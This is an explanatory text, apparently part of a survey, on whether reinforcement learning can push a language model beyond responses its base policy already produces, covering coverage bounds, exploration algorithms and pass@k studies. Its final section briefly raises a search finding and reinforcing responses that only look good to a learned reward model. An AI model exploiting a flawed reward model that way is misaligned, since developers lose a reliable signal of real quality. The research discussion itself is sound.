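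## Whether good policies are within reach of the base policy

Any search for errors or excellent responses covers only text that some policy writes, and that policy usually starts as the base policy. If the base policy occasionally writes an excellent response, a developer can sample many responses and pick the best, or train the policy to write such responses more often. If it almost never does, the search has nothing to select or reinforce.

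### How many draws a good response takes

If each draw produces a good response with probability p, then

chance of at least one good response in N draws = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To have a 95% chance of sampling a response at least once, the number of draws N has to be about 3/p, where p is the probability that the base policy produces that response on a single draw. A response with a probability of 1 in 100 takes about 300 draws. One with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about three billion, which at 500 tokens per response is 1.5 trillion tokens for a single prompt.

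The coverage coefficient expresses the same idea for whole policies. Huang and colleagues used an average of the ratio between a good policy's probabilities and the base policy's. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use its largest value:

C_max = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x) over all prompts and responses

Here π* is the best policy for the true reward under a KL penalty. If π* nearly always gives a response that the base policy gives with probability p, then C_max is about 1/p. That is about 100 in the first example and a billion in the second.

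A search that learns from its own samples has to come across a good response, or something that points to it, before it can make that response more likely. The formula for the KL-penalised policy leaves out this step, so it makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose the one-in-a-billion response is one point better than every other response. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies its weight by exp(20), about 485 million, which raises its probability to 33%. With β = 0.1, even the ideal policy produces the response only about once in 45,000 draws, because a one-point advantage can raise its probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

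### Saving labels without saving samples

Foster and colleagues count the judgments a method needs separately from the responses it has to draw. They study policies that reweight the base policy according to a weighted sum of d features, much like a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

For rewards that range over one point and a large enough d (8,000 is enough when β = 0.05), they prove that a method must either ask for judgments on at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or draw at least on the order of

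min( C_max, e^(1/(2β)) )

responses. The second term is about 22,000 when β = 0.05. The proof hides a single excellent response. Other policies in the family almost never write it unless their weights already nearly match the right ones. A method can guess at weights, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or it can keep drawing from the base policy until the response turns up by chance.

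However, poor coverage need not raise the number of judgments. Foster and colleagues show this with a two-stage algorithm called SpannerSampling. The first stage draws many pairs of responses from the base policy, but asks for a judgment only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier judged pairs cover poorly. Such directions run out, so the number of judgments stays bounded no matter how many pairs the algorithm draws. The second stage repeatedly fits a reward model, reweights the base policy by the model's estimates, and has new samples judged. It ignores the estimates for responses in directions that the first stage covered poorly.

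Leaving out constants and logarithms, for a target regret ε below β, the algorithm needs

- M = d² / (β · ε) judgments
- C_max · M² / β² draws

Coverage affects the amount of computation but not the number of judgments. The guarantee by Xie and colleagues bounds only the number of judgments, which qualifies their claim that XPO can explore beyond the base policy whatever its coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only with policies from this family can always keep both judgments and computing time manageable, whatever training loss it uses. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. SpannerSampling avoids this obstacle by filtering and rejecting responses after drawing them.

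These lower bounds describe worst cases, in which nothing a method is likely to sample gives a useful clue to the best response. With real text, likely samples often do give such clues. For example, a proof with one faulty step may resemble a correct proof closely enough that feedback on the faulty proof helps the search find the correct one.

### Exploring one step at a time

A long response can have a tiny probability even when each of its steps is fairly likely. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the base policy gets each step right half the time. It writes the whole proof correctly about once in a billion attempts, since 2³⁰ is 1.07 billion. If a search could check each step and continue from the last correct one, it would need about two attempts per step, or about 60 attempted steps in total.

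Foster and colleagues prove a related result for their second algorithm, which gets feedback only on complete responses. It learns how to choose each step, working backward from the last, and returns to partial responses to try different continuations. The number of draws it needs depends on the coverage of the worst single step (2 in the example) rather than the coverage of the whole response (2³⁰).

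The gain depends on the strong assumption that, at every step, the best policy reweights the base policy's choices by a weighted sum of known features. This can fail even if the rewards have that form. The bound also grows much faster with its other quantities than the bound for SpannerSampling does, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

### Searching by novelty

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested whether a language model's own internal activations can guide a search towards unfamiliar responses. Their method, RepExp, represents each response by a list of 512 numbers, h, computed from the model's activations much as in DEPO. The novelty of a response is

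hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λ · I + (sum of h·hᵀ over the responses already chosen)

This is nearly the expression under the square root in AdvPO's uncertainty estimate, but it doesn't involve a reward model. If λ = 1 and every h has length 1, novelty falls from 1 for a response in an entirely new direction to 0.1 for one that has the same h as nine earlier choices.

The first experiments left the language model unchanged. For each problem, the researchers drew a large pool of responses, picked one at random, and then repeatedly added the most novel one left. They counted how many responses an automatic checker had to examine before it found a correct one. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RepExp was more than 50% more efficient than random selection on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. On the hardest questions in the number puzzle Game of 24, another model needed about a third as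 many checks with RepExp as with random selection.

The gain was much larger in a test on protein design, where RepExp took 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein sequence, compared with 240.3 for random picking. The checks used another model's predictions instead of laboratory tests, which would be the main expense in practice.

This kind of selection reduces the number of responses that need checking but not the number that need sampling, because the correct response has to be in the pool already. It also depends on the quality of the activations, and the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. The method also did not help at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices more random. The researchers suspect that incoherent text looked novel without being more likely to be correct.

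Tuyls and colleagues then added the novelty score to the reward during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME, GRPO with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as ordinary GRPO did in 256. With many attempts, GRPO with the bonus matched or beat the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO did worse. The bonus also shifted the model towards responses that the untrained model was less likely to produce, whereas ordinary GRPO shifted it towards more likely ones. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a rival method that gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers did slightly better than the bonus at up to 64 attempts.

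### New abilities or more frequent ones

The dispute over whether training can reach beyond the base policy widened in 2025, after Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts succeeded, a measure usually called pass@k. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at N = 128. The pattern also appeared in programming and visual reasoning.

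Training can raise a policy's average success on a single attempt while lowering its average success within many attempts. Suppose a base policy solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Average success on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while average success within 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

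Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that a model trained from it could solve. The base model was also quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every N.

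One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a task with only 30 possible answers, where a base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts. Random guessing would solve each problem within 128 attempts 99% of the time. The objection matters less for programming, where a random guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's reasoning on rarely solved problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems that they could classify.

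In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (October 2026), Zeng and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns. Many researchers had expected training to add abilities there, because base models have rarely encountered such tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma base model completed over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the trained version completed 56%.

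| Result over 128 attempts on WebShop | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

In tests of 14 pairs of models on three benchmarks, the base model gained more from extra attempts than the trained one in 36 of the 42 cases. A model that usually succeeds on its first attempt has less to gain from trying again, so the base model did not necessarily solve more tasks in all 36. The base models also had help from a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool commands, which on one benchmark raised their average success within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. Some of what looks like a missing ability may therefore be a failure to follow a format.

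Another October paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, suggests that a trained model's total understates what it learned from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Policy | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
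|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combination kept most of the trained model's accuracy and more of the base model's variety. Its lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is larger than chance would explain, but its lead over the base model may not be. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that training created solutions the base model could never write.

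### When training extends the reach

The clearest obstacle to new abilities is a lack of successes to learn from. Because GRPO measures each reward against its group's average, a group where every response fails contributes nothing to training. When a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a success only 8% of the time.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using a small number of solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, the researchers found the problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, success within 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points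 with GRPO alone. The models could solve more problems, but the new solutions came from the stronger model, which fits what Yue and colleagues found.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to combine skills without a teacher's solutions. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues first taught a model two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), which it had not been trained to do, and the skill carried over to new settings. However, in Qu's own tests on three small language models, models that performed every individual operation reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Given a modest number of worked combinations, the models produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

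In late 2026 researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds, but the evidence indicates that it depends on what the base policy can already do. Standard training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, and often loses rare ones. It can build new combinations when the policy has the component skills and occasionally puts them together. When complete solutions never appear, the developer needs another source of them, such as a teacher or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to what much longer training of larger models could achieve.

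### Far from the data

All these tests of new abilities use answers or outcomes that a program can check. They measure whether a policy can produce a good response, but not whether a learned reward model would recognise it. If one response in 256 is correct, a checker will find it, but a reward model has to score it above the other 255. Even if the model ranked the correct response above each wrong one 99% of the time, and these comparisons were independent, it would pick the correct response only about 8% of the time.

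Rare responses are also the ones a reward model is most likely to misjudge. Suppose the model's root-mean-square error ε on the base policy's responses is 0.01. A full-point error on 1 in 10,000 of those responses would account for all of it, so the model can completely misjudge a rare kind of response while its average error stays small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound on regret proved by Huang and colleagues, ¼ · ε√C, rules out any useful guarantee once C reaches 160,000.

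Collecting more comparisons from the base policy helps little. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses. It would include about 2,000 examples of a kind of response that makes up 1% of the base policy's output, but would have only a 0.02% chance of including even one example of a kind that makes up a billionth.

A weaker KL penalty, a bonus for novelty and a teacher's solutions can all lead a policy to responses that the base policy would almost never write. If a reliable checker scores those responses, the main risk is wasted computation. A learned reward model adds the risk that the search will find and reinforce a response that only looks good, and Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without increasing this risk. The best response may be one that the base policy would write once in a billion draws, but the reward model's training data would contain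 almost no comparisons relevant to scoring it.
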